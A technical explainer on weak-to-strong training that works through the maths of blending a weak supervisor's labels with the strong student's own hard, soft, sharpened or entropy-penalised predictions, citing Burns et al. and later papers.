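# Hard versus soft targets for a strong student's own predictions in weak-to-strong training

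## What is blended when a student learns partly from its own predictions?

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the strong student) learns a task from labels that a less capable model (the weak supervisor) produced. Some of the labels are wrong, and a student that fits them closely learns the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. One remedy is to train the student on a target that combines the supervisor's label with the student's own current prediction. That prediction is a probability, which a developer can round to a plain yes or no, leave unchanged, push part of the way toward certainty, or multiply by the supervisor's probability.

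Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI were concerned that people will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Because this is hard to study directly, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor.

### Three models and one ratio

A weak-to-strong experiment needs three trained models. The supervisor is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. Burns and colleagues split each dataset in their language tasks in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. The student is a large pretrained model that trains on these weak labels, without any true labels. The third model is another copy of the large model, trained on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

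The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 72%. The student has closed 12 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. Its PGR would be 1 at 90% accuracy, 0 at 60% and −0.2 at 54%. The ratio becomes erratic when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 89% and the ceiling 90%, half a point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, excluded four of its 25 datasets because all three models were practically perfect on them.

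Researchers still use this setup. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps and formula, as does *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, while the best method that two of the researchers tuned by hand reached 0.23.

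### Why not just fit the weak labels?

A student that reproduced every weak label, on new examples as well as old ones, would be only as accurate as its supervisor, so its PGR would be zero. It would fit the training labels perfectly but fail at the purpose of the training, which is to outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues expected plain fine-tuning to produce such a student if the training data were unlimited.

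With limited data, the student stops well short of fully imitating its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 fine-tuned on labels from a much smaller GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. The pretrained student already knows a good deal about the task and uses the labels mostly to identify which task is meant. But training still pulls it toward imitation. Stopping each language run at its best point, as judged by true labels, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than letting it run to the end, though this method can't be used in a real application, where nobody has the true labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors.

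In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the training data favour the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb, while the student's prior, formed in pretraining, favours the truth. Adding the student's own prediction to the target gives that prior more weight. Whether this helps depends on how good the prior is on the examples where the student and supervisor disagree.

### Logits, probabilities and cross-entropy

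Take a task with yes-or-no answers. For each example the student computes a logit z, a number that can be anything from very negative to very positive, and converts it into a probability p of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or the other way round, z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.9 to 2.20, and 0.3 to −0.85. With more than two classes, the model computes one logit per class, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

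A label or target q is hard if it is exactly 0 or 1 and soft if it lies in between. Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction p fits a target q:

CE(q, p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Burns and colleagues write the cross-entropy loss with the prediction first and the target second. For a target of 0.3 and a prediction of 0.9, the loss is 1.64. For a fixed target q, the loss is smallest when the prediction p equals q. Its slope with respect to the logit is p − q, so a training step moves the prediction toward the target by changing the logit in proportion to the gap between them. The minimum loss is the target's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, which is 0.69 for a target of 0.5, 0.61 for 0.3, 0.33 for 0.9 and zero for a hard label.

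Temperature controls how soft a probability is. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) divided the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, so a higher T gave softer probabilities. They were training small models to match large ones, the reverse of weak-to-strong training, and they wanted soft targets because the small probabilities carry information. For example, a model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so a soft target can only carry a degree of confidence.

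The sharpness k = 1/T multiplies the student's logits before they become a target, which is simpler here than dividing by the temperature T. At k = 1 the probability is unchanged, and as k grows the probability approaches 0 or 1.

### One blended target or two losses

Write w for the weak label and s for the student's own target, whatever form that takes. The blend weight α is the student's share. The blended target is

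m = (1 − α) · w + α · s

With α = 0 this is ordinary weak-to-strong training, and with α = 1 the supervisor has no say. The training loss is the cross-entropy CE(m, p). Because the two shares add up to one, 1 − m equals (1 − α)(1 − w) + α(1 − s). Putting both expressions into the formula for cross-entropy and collecting terms gives

CE(m, p) = (1 − α) · CE(w, p) + α · CE(s, p)

Training on one mixed target is equivalent to adding two weighted losses, one that pulls the student toward the supervisor and one that pulls it toward its own target. For example, suppose the supervisor's label is w = 0.3, the student's own target is s = 1, its current prediction is p = 0.9, and α = ½. The mixed target is then 0.65, and its cross-entropy is 0.87. The two separate losses are 1.64 and 0.11, and their average is also 0.87.

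Burns and colleagues write their loss both ways, and *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) uses the same identity for a model that learns from true labels and a teacher's predictions. The identity holds only if both terms use the same prediction p. Hinton and colleagues also averaged two cross-entropies, but they computed the student's probabilities at a high temperature in one and at a temperature of 1 in the other, so the two losses can't be combined into one cross-entropy with a single target.

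### Four forms of the student's contribution

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and the blend weight is ½.

| Form | What happens to the student's 0.9 | Own target | Final target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | rounded to the nearer class | 1 | 0.65 |
| Soft | left as it is | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Sharpened, k = 2 | logit doubled, from 2.20 to 4.39 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
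| Product | logit added to the supervisor's, 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 | (already combined) | 0.79 |

Hard and soft targets are the two extremes of the sharpened form. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) study models that retrain on their own outputs and use a multiplier β to tune the targets anywhere from soft to hard.

The product method instead multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "yes" and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "no", and rescales them to sum to one. The result already includes the weak label, so the plain form of this method has no blend weight. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) derived this form in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* by finding which combination of a noisy label and a model's prediction gives the lowest error after retraining. In their simplest setting,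 where a fixed share of labels is flipped at random, the best combination adds the log-odds from the label, the log-odds from the prediction and a term for how common each class is. If 30% of labels are wrong, a label of "no" contributes −0.85, the same as the soft weak label of 0.3 in the table.

One of the agents' methods in Wen and colleagues similarly multiplies the evidence in the weak label by a prior taken from the strong model. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat preferences, but it also estimates how unreliable each weak label is and uses two rounds of relabelling, so the score provides little evidence about multiplication alone. When the researchers tried the method on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They attributed this to the strong model's own preferences being too faint to correct many labels.

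In the example, all four targets favor "yes", although the supervisor's label favored "no". This is due more to the blend weight α than to the form of the student's own target. With α = ¼, the hard, soft and sharpened targets become 0.48, 0.45 and 0.47, which all favor "no", and switching among the three changes the target by less than changing α did. But the table shows only one training step. The student's own target changes whenever its prediction changes, and a small difference can build up over thousands of steps.

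Whether the student's own predictions are used as hard or soft targets is a separate choice from whether the weak labels are hard or soft. Burns and colleagues gave the student the supervisor's full probabilities on language tasks but only its most likely move on chess puzzles.

### From unlabelled data to weak supervisors

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have labels and most have none. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added a term to the loss that penalises uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples. They assumed that classes are well separated, so a good classifier should rarely make uncertain predictions. In their tests on artificial data, the average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a model that had every label, and unlabelled examples helped most where the classes overlapped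 least. They also showed that self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has assigned itself, is a special case of their method.

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought self-training to deep networks with a simple method. At every update, it treated the network's most likely class for each unlabelled image as the true label. The weight on these pseudo-labels rose slowly from zero, because too much weight too early disrupted training. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, the method reduced the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee argued that it amounts to entropy minimisation, since hard targets push predictions toward certainty. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024), most later methods in image recognition kept hard targets for that reason.

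Both of these methods use the model's own prediction only where an example has no label. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, worked with training data in which some labels were wrong and others were missing. Where an example had a label, their target was a weighted mix of that label and the network's current prediction. They tested a soft version and a hard one, and pointed out that a multiplier on the logits connects the two. (They call the multiplier T, though it is the inverse of Hinton's temperature, and their β is the label's share, 1 − α.) They suggested intermediate values of the multiplier but did not test them. They also warned that a learner that distrusts its labels too much risks "ending up with a delusional agent".

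The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues closely resembles Reed's hard version, with a threshold that adapts to each batch and a blend weight that rises early in training. They call it a "self-bootstrapping loss" and credit all three earlier papers. (Elsewhere in the paper, they use "bootstrapping" for a chain of increasingly large models in which each one labels data for the next.) The biggest change between 2014 and 2023 was the source of the wrong labels. Much of the work on noisy labels assumes random errors, which give a network no rule to learn. But a weak supervisor tends to make errors on particular kinds of example, and a capable student can learn the pattern.

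## What does a thresholded hard target do to the student?

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues is the best-known use of a hard target in weak-to-strong training, and several later papers use it as a baseline. Thresholding divides the student's possible predictions into two regions, one rounded to 0 and the other to 1. A large enough blend weight can keep the student in whichever region it reached early in training, even though rounding a prediction of 0.9 to 1 changes the target only a little.

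### One training step

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained with batches of 32 examples. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. The student predicts a probability of "yes", p, for every example.
2. The training program chooses a threshold t so that exactly half of the predictions in the batch lie above it. Examples above the threshold get the own target s = 1, and the rest get s = 0.
3. The program mixes the own target with the weak label to get the blended target m.
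4. It computes the cross-entropy between m and p, averages it over the batch and updates the student's weights.

Written as two losses, the confidence loss for one example is

L = (1 − α) · CE(w, p) + α · CE(s, p), where s = 1 if p > t, and otherwise s = 0

The threshold depends on how the predictions in a batch rank, so it can differ from 0.5. In a batch of four with predictions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The third example therefore gets a target of "no", although the student assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), a theoretical analysis that also tests the loss, describes the threshold as deciding whether to round a prediction. But the original formula rounds every prediction and uses the threshold only to choose the direction.

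Putting half of each batch on either side of the threshold assumes that half of the true answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues met this assumption by randomly dropping examples from the larger class whenever it made up more than 55% of a dataset, until the classes were equal. For unbalanced data, they recommend computing the share from the supervisor's predictions.

For each batch, the code that Burns and colleagues published averages the weak labels and sets the threshold so that the same share of the student's predictions becomes "yes". If the weak labels in a batch of 32 average 0.6, then 19 examples get a hard "yes". The code also applies a stop-gradient to the hard target, so that training treats it as a fixed number. This makes no difference unless p is exactly at the threshold, because a tiny change in p otherwise leaves s at 0 or 1. The stop-gradient matters much more for a soft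 target, which changes whenever p does.

The blend weight α rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues tuned their settings using only smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, so they did not tune the 0.75 on GPT-4.

The published code has a different warm-up. For the first 10% of training, it multiplies the maximum weight by the fraction of all training completed. With the default maximum of 0.5, α therefore rises to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. According to a warning in the code's documentation, its settings differ from those in the paper, but other researchers have built on them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, used the defaults.

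### How the gradient changes at the threshold

The slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit is p − m. Splitting m into its two parts gives

slope = (1 − α)(p − w) + α(p − s)

Training moves the logit against the slope, so a positive slope lowers the probability of "yes" and a negative one raises it. The first term pulls the student's prediction toward the weak label. The second pulls it toward 1 if it is above the threshold and toward 0 if it is below.

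Take a threshold of 0.5. For a prediction of 0.51, the second term is −0.49α, a strong upward push. At 0.99 it is only −0.01α. At 0.49 it is +0.49α, an equally strong push downward. The hard target thus pushes hardest on the predictions the student is least sure of, and the direction of the push depends on which side of the threshold they happen to fall. (An entropy penalty also drives predictions toward certainty, but it exerts no push at exactly 0.5.)

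Despite its name, the confidence loss does not always make the student more confident. It does when the two models agree. For example, if the weak label is 0.8 and the student also favours "yes", the mixed target at α = 0.75 is 0.95. When they disagree, the effect depends on the weak label. With α = ½, a student at 0.7 moves up only if the weak label is above 0.4. Below 0.4, the student loses confidence, though less than it would if it trained on the weak label alone.

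### When a disagreement survives

Suppose the student can fit one example without affecting its predictions on any other, and the threshold stays at 0.5. The student currently favours "yes", so its own target is 1 and the mixed target is (1 − α)w + α. Its prediction moves toward that number. If the number is above 0.5, the prediction stops there and the answer stays "yes". If it is below 0.5, the prediction crosses the threshold on the way, the own target drops to 0, and the mixed target falls further, to (1 − α)w. The "yes" therefore survives only if

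(1 − α)w + α > 0.5, or equivalently w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

By the same argument, a "no" stays a "no" only if w < 0.5 / (1 − α). The table shows both conditions for three blend weights, and then an example with a student at p = 0.7 whose supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3.

| α | "Yes" survives if | "No" survives if | Mixed target at the start | First move | Final prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
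| 0.2 | w > 0.375 | w < 0.625 | 0.44 | down | 0.24, now "no" |
| 0.5 | w > 0 | w < 1 | 0.65 | down | 0.65, still "yes" |
| 0.75 | always | always | 0.825 | up | 0.825, still "yes" |

At α = 0.2, a student that disagrees with the supervisor switches to the supervisor's answer unless the weak label is close to 0.5. The student in the table ends at 0.24, which is further from its initial prediction than the weak label was. When α is 0.5 or higher, no soft weak label can reverse the student's answer, however confident the supervisor is, and the label affects only how confident the student becomes. At α = 0.75 even that effect is limited, because the prediction can settle only at 0.25 or below, or at 0.75 or above.

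Both of the maximum weights that Burns and colleagues chose are therefore in the range where the student's answer sustains itself, but the higher weight protects it better. With a threshold of 0.5, the loss has two minima, one on each side of the threshold, and a peak of 0.69 between them. For a weak label of 0.3 and α = ½, the minimum on the "yes" side is at 0.65 and has a loss of 0.65, only 0.05 below the peak. At α = 0.75, the minimum is at 0.825 and has a loss of 0.46, which is 0.23 below the peak. In both cases the minimum on the supervisor's side is lower, but gradient descent finds the one on the side where it starts. In real training, updates from other examples constantly shift the prediction, and they can push it over the low barrier much more easily than over the high one.

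Those other examples are also the main reason the condition is only a guide. The student fits all examples with the same weights, and Burns and colleagues trained it for only two passes through the data, which is too few to fit each example separately. If the student can't distinguish the examples in a group, it can learn only one answer for all of them, and the w in the condition becomes the group's average weak label.

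### What the warm-up protects

During the warm-up, the weak label can still override the student's prediction. If the student predicts "yes" and the weak label is 0.3, the combined target favors "yes" only once α exceeds 0.29. α reaches that value after about 11% of training if its maximum is 0.5, and after about 8% if its maximum is 0.75. If the weak label is 0.1, α must exceed 0.44, which takes 18% or 12% of training, respectively.

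The student needs this period because, at first, only the weak labels carry any information about the task. In the published code, the new output layer starts with all its weights at zero, so the student initially predicts 0.5 for every example. Rounding these predictions would put every example in the same class.

Training makes two passes through the data, so its first 20% covers only 40% of the examples. The student first sees the other 60% after α has reached its maximum. It starts on these examples with whatever rule it has learned so far, and a contrary weak label is no longer enough to change its answer. If that rule is the intended task, the student will keep answering correctly where the supervisor is wrong.

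Burns and colleagues found evidence of this on language tasks. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less often than students trained on weak labels alone, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the true labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on. The loss also reduced the damage from training too long. For large capability gaps, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak ones added only about 5 percentage points of PGR, compared with about 15 for training on weak labels alone.

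### Errors that confirm themselves

The same mechanism preserves the student's mistakes. Suppose the right answer is "no", the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1, and the student leans slightly the wrong way, at 0.55. With α = ½ and a threshold of 0.5, the mixed target is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, the same as the student's current prediction. The slope is therefore zero, and the student learns nothing from a correct and confident label. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.775, so training makes the student more confident in its mistake. Rounding makes this worse because it turns a nearly undecided 0.55 and a firm 0.99 into the same hard target of 1.

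Researchers in semi-supervised learning met this problem earlier. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls it confirmation bias, meaning that a network overfits to its own wrong predictions. One of its remedies is to include a minimum number of labelled examples in every batch, so that the network keeps training on correct labels. A weak-to-strong student has no correct labels to rely on. It has a weak label for every example, but under the survival condition one such label can do little once α reaches 0.5.

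Early errors are the most dangerous. In *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), image classifiers trained with as few as two labels per class corrected their early wrong pseudo-labels only slightly as training went on. Better pseudo-labels helped more the earlier they were added. A weak-to-strong student starts from a much better position, with a pretrained model's knowledge and thousands of mostly correct labels, but the risk from early errors is still a good reason to keep α low at first. It also makes the length of the warm-up important. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* reports that the warm-up phase needs careful tuning, which is hard to do without true labels.

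Self-training can also raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that training language models repeatedly on their own output changes their confidence far more than their knowledge. Selecting the training data by the model's own confidence increased its overconfidence, although the paper tested this with only one random seed. These models had no supervisor's labels to limit the effect, so it is probably weaker with the confidence loss. But the calculations above show a shift in the same direction, since a weak label of 0.8 and a student that only leaned toward "yes" produced a target of 0.95. A developer should not read the trained student's 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

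In one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.2% on yes-or-no reading questions, slightly below its supervisor's 64.9%. This would happen if training reinforced the student's own errors, but the experiment did not test for that, and the same loss helped on science questions with an equally poor supervisor.

### What balancing adds

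With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the student could also end up giving the same answer to everything. If a change in its shared weights pushes all its predictions above 0.5, every target made from its own predictions becomes "yes". If the weak labels average 0.5, the mixed targets then average 0.75 at α = ½ and 0.875 at α = 0.75, and none is below 0.5. Nothing in the loss then forces any answer back to "no", even though the student would be right only half the time on balanced data.

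The adaptive threshold removes this trap. However high the predictions are, half of the student's own targets are "no", so the mixed targets again average 0.5 and pull the average prediction down. An example keeps its "yes" only if it ranks in the upper half of its batch. For any threshold t, the condition for a "yes" to survive becomes w > (t − α) / (1 − α). With α = ½ and a weak label of 0.3, the mixed target is 0.65, which keeps the answer at "yes" if the threshold is 0.5 or 0.6, but not if it is 0.7.

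In practice, students seem rarely to end up giving one answer throughout. Burns and colleagues report that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, and a significant benefit in a few settings. Their weak labels came from balanced data, and the warm-up gave the student time to learn from them before its own answers counted for much, so most students probably never came close to giving a single answer. Balancing seems to matter more for losses that only reward predictions far from 0.5. With those losses, they saw negative results when they left balancing out or when the classes were highly unequal.

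Balancing also gives the student information about how common each answer is, which is in neither the weak labels nor its own predictions. This does harm when the information is wrong. If only 3 of the 32 examples in a batch are truly "yes", a rule that calls half of them "yes" makes the student's own target wrong for at least 13 examples, even if the student ranks all 32 perfectly. The version in the published code avoids this as long as the supervisor's average is right, and Burns and colleagues found their weak labels to be generally well calibrated. But if a supervisor answers "yes" too often, the threshold carries that bias into the part of the target that is supposed to come from the student.

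Even with perfectly balanced data, the number of true "yes" answers in a random batch of 32 differs from 16 by 2.2 on average, so a student that ranked every example correctly would still get wrong targets from its own predictions on about 7% of them. If a batch has 18 true "yes" examples, the two that rank lowest get s = 0, even if the student gives them a probability of 0.95, and the push against these correct predictions is almost as strong as a hard target can make it. With batches of 256, the share of wrong targets falls to 2.5%.

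So an example's target depends on which other examples are in its batch. In batches of 32, a prediction that ranks above 60% of the student's predictions on the whole dataset would land in the upper half about 87% of the time and get the label "no" in roughly one batch in eight. Its target would average 0.87 over many batches, and examples closer to the middle would average closer to 0.5. Random batches therefore soften the hard target somewhat for borderline cases. But with only two passes through the data, each example gets only two targets, so for the student the variation is mostly noise.

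The threshold also complicates training, because the program has to collect the predictions for a whole batch before it can compute the loss for any example. EleutherAI processed one example at a time to fit its models into memory, so it set the threshold at the median of the 32 most recent predictions. Since the student's weights changed after every 32 examples, that median usually included some predictions from before the latest update.

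## What changes when the student's own target stays soft?

A soft target leaves the student's probability unrounded, so s = p and the blended target is m = (1 − α)w + αp. If the training program applies a stop-gradient to the p inside the target, the student's own target contributes nothing to the gradient. Otherwise, it becomes an entropy penalty.

### A fixed soft target cancels out

With the soft target, the slope of the loss, p − m, becomes

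slope = p − (1 − α)w − αp = (1 − α)(p − w)

When the student's own target stays soft, its part of the slope is α(p − p), which is zero because the target equals the prediction. The total slope is therefore the slope of ordinary weak-label training multiplied by 1 − α. This holds for any number of classes.

A student at 0.7 with a weak label of 0.3 therefore drifts to 0.3 at any blend weight below 1. At α = 0.75, its gradients are a quarter of their normal size, which under plain gradient descent is the same as cutting the learning rate to a quarter. Adam, the optimiser that EleutherAI used, removes most of this difference because it divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor cancels out. Where the smaller steps matter, their effect can be mistaken for a benefit of the soft target, since students often do better when training stops early. A fair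 test would compare the soft target with training on weak labels alone at an equally reduced learning rate.

This is an easy mistake to make. Burns and colleagues' published code applies a stop-gradient to the hard target, where it is harmless. A developer who deleted only the rounding step would remove the student's contribution without getting an error message. The problem would not show up in the reported loss either, because a stop-gradient changes the loss's slope but not its value.

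The cancellation occurs only if the target comes from the student's current prediction. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, adapted image models to unfamiliar data with soft targets from a copy of the model that they updated once per epoch (one pass through the data). An older copy exerts a pull, α(p − p_old), toward the student's earlier prediction. With α = ½ and a weak label of 0.3, a student that starts at 0.7 and fits its target in every epoch moves to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.35. The old copy slows the student's imitation of the weak label but doesn't stop it unless the developer never updates the copy.

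### Without a stop-gradient, it penalises uncertainty

If training can also change the student through the target, the own term is CE(p, p), which is the entropy of the student's prediction. The loss is then

L = (1 − α) · CE(w, p) + α · H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

EleutherAI derives this form for weak-to-strong training. Reed and colleagues also describe their soft version as equivalent to an entropy penalty, but that is true only if the gradient passes through the target, and most methods block that gradient. *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection* (2020) compares several losses and calls entropy minimisation the only one, to its authors' knowledge, that sends the gradient through the target. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) also sends the gradient through the target, using soft labels from a teacher whose weights depend on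 the student's.

The push on the logit follows from the chain rule. The entropy changes with p at a rate of ln((1 − p)/p), which is −z, and p changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p). Since training moves against the slope, the penalty pushes the logit by

α · z · p(1 − p)

The push is zero at p = 0.5, where a hard target's push is strongest. It grows to a maximum of 0.22α at p = 0.82, then falls as p approaches 1 because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than z grows.

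For the same student at 0.7 and weak label of 0.3, with α = ½, the weak label pushes the logit down by 0.20. The entropy penalty pushes it up by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the hard target. Both students lose confidence at first, but the one with the hard target settles at 0.65 and still answers "yes". With the entropy penalty, the weak label's downward push is stronger than the penalty's upward push all the way to 0.5. Below 0.5, the penalty also pushes towards "no", so the student ends up at 0.10, a more confident "no" than the weak label's 0.3.

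At α = 0.75, the weak label pulls the student down by only 0.10, while the entropy penalty pushes it up by 0.13 and the hard target by 0.23, so either one now moves the student toward its own answer. The student settles at 0.90 with the entropy penalty and 0.825 with the hard target. For this student and label, the entropy penalty begins to outweigh the weak label at α = 0.69.

With the entropy penalty, unlike the hard target, the outcome depends on how confident each model is. At α = 0.75 and a weak label of 0.3, a student keeps its "yes" only if it starts above about 0.60. With a weak label of 0.1, it loses its "yes" however confident it was. The student therefore loses some correct disagreements, but the supervisor can also correct its weakly held mistakes. The student that wrongly leaned toward "yes" at 0.55, and learned nothing from a weak label of 0.1 under the hard target, now learns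 the right answer. At α = ½, the entropy penalty pushes it toward "yes" with a strength of only 0.02, while the weak label pulls it toward "no" with a strength of 0.23.

### From soft to hard by degrees

A developer can also keep the stop-gradient and sharpen the target. Write σ for the function that converts a logit into a probability, so that p = σ(z). The sharpened target is

s = σ(kz) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

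Reed and colleagues proposed this family, using an inverted temperature T in place of k. Their T = 2 sharpens the target, whereas a distillation temperature of 2 softens it, so copying a setting from one paper to another without checking the convention can reverse its effect.

The slope of the student's own term is

α(σ(z) − σ(kz))

If k is below 1, the target lies between the student's prediction and 0.5, so the term makes the student less confident. At k = 0, every target is 0.5. At k = 1, the two parts cancel, as shown above. If k is above 1, the target is more extreme than the prediction and pushes the student further toward the answer it already rates more likely. As k grows, the target approaches a hard target with a fixed threshold of 0.5, without the class balancing in Burns and colleagues' loss.

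If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and k = 2, the target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. The next table compares the push toward "yes" from this target with the push from the other forms, before multiplying by α.

| Student's prediction | Soft, stop-gradient | k = 2, stop-gradient | Entropy penalty | Hard, threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
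| 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When the student's prediction is near 0.5, doubling the logits has almost the same effect as the entropy penalty. When the prediction is confident, doubling the logits has an effect closer to that of the hard target, and the entropy penalty has a stronger effect than either.

These differences determine where a student at 0.7 ends up when the weak label is 0.3, if it can fit this example without affecting others:

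| Own target | Final prediction, α = 0.5 | Final prediction, α = 0.75 | "Yes" survives at α = 0.75 if the student starts above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, stop-gradient | 0.30 | 0.30 | never survives |
| k = 2, stop-gradient | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Hard, threshold 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.50 |

At α = ½, a student with a moderately sharpened target still ends up agreeing with the weak label. The student in this example keeps its "yes" only if k is above about 5.4. If the weak label were 0.1, k would have to be about 24. A target can therefore be nearly hard for confident predictions and still fail to preserve a disagreement, because its push toward "yes" weakens as the student's prediction falls toward 0.5.

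Rusak and colleagues analysed a similar family with separate temperatures for the model that makes the targets and the model that learns from them. They studied a linear model with two data points and no outside labels, and asked when its predictions collapse to 0.5 for every input. In terms of k, they proved that the predictions do not collapse if k is above 1 with a stop-gradient, or above ½ without one. Near 0.5, the outward push on the logit is about α(k − 1)z/4 with a stop-gradient and α(2k − 1)z/4 without, which change sign at the same two values. These boundaries also roughly matched where training succeeded or failed on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels prevent a complete collapse, but a k below the boundary still pulls the student's predictions toward 0.5.

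Reed and colleagues suggested learning the multiplier k for each dataset. Choosing k requires a measure of success other than the training loss, such as accuracy on true labels. For any fixed prediction other than 0.5, the loss falls as k grows, so training k to reduce that loss would keep raising k until the target was hard.

### Does theory favour a less uncertain student?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* concludes that lower entropy in the student's predictions favours weak-to-strong generalization. The result concerns averages over the data and over the randomness in training both models. Earlier results of this kind assumed that mixing any two possible students gives another possible student, and that the student could represent the true answers exactly. This analysis needs neither assumption. With error measured as cross-entropy against the true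 answers, and every term averaged, its bound is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − CE(p, w) + H(p) + ε

The paper bases its conclusion on H(p), since lower entropy lowers the bound, but p also appears in the preceding term, −CE(p, w). The sum of the two terms is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to w, a measure of how far the student's prediction is from the supervisor's. For a weak label of 0.3, student predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same entropy, but the divergence is 0.12 for the first and 0.79 for the second. The bound therefore falls as the student disagrees more with the supervisor, and reducing entropy lowers it only when doing so increases that disagreement.

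Whether the student is right to disagree affects the bound only through the residual ε, which is the size of the student's error multiplied by the distance, in log-probabilities, between the student and an average of the supervisors that could have produced that student. Suppose the supervisor is fixed and gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.9. If the answer is "yes", ε is 0.32, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.48. If the answer is "no", ε is 2.84, which exceeds the disagreement of 0.79, and the bound guarantees nothing. The paper proves that the residual vanishes in one regression example with squared loss and a very large student, but says that a formal argument for cross-entropy is difficult.

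Confidence therefore helps where it correlates with accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) raised language models' reasoning scores by minimising entropy without labels, and found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response.

The Bregman analysis does not distinguish hard targets from soft ones, because its bound depends on the finished student's predictions and not on the target that produced them. The paper describes the hard-target loss of Burns and colleagues as entropy minimisation, and its experiments include that loss but no entropy penalty. However, the hard-target loss and an entropy penalty can lead to opposite answers. In the example at α = ½, the student with the entropy penalty adopts the supervisor's answer and is less uncertain, ending at 0.10 with an entropy of 0.33, while the student with the hard target ends at 0.65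 with an entropy of 0.65.

The paper's own method trains partly with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. This also reduces the entropy of the student's predictions, but it pushes them toward the answer the supervisor favours. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, reverse cross-entropy alone trains the student to predict "no" with full confidence.

### The cost in calibration

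A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Sharpening worsens calibration even when the two models agree. Suppose both give "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a group of examples where "yes" is right 70% of the time. At α = ½, the plain soft target with a stop-gradient leaves the student at 0.70, while sharpening with k = 2 moves it to 0.83, the hard target to 0.85 and the entropy penalty to 0.90. At α = 0.75, the last three figures become 0.92, 0.93 and 0.97. "Yes" is still right only 70% of the time, so the entropy penalty harms calibration most on these examples, although at α = ½ it protects disagreements less well than the hard target.

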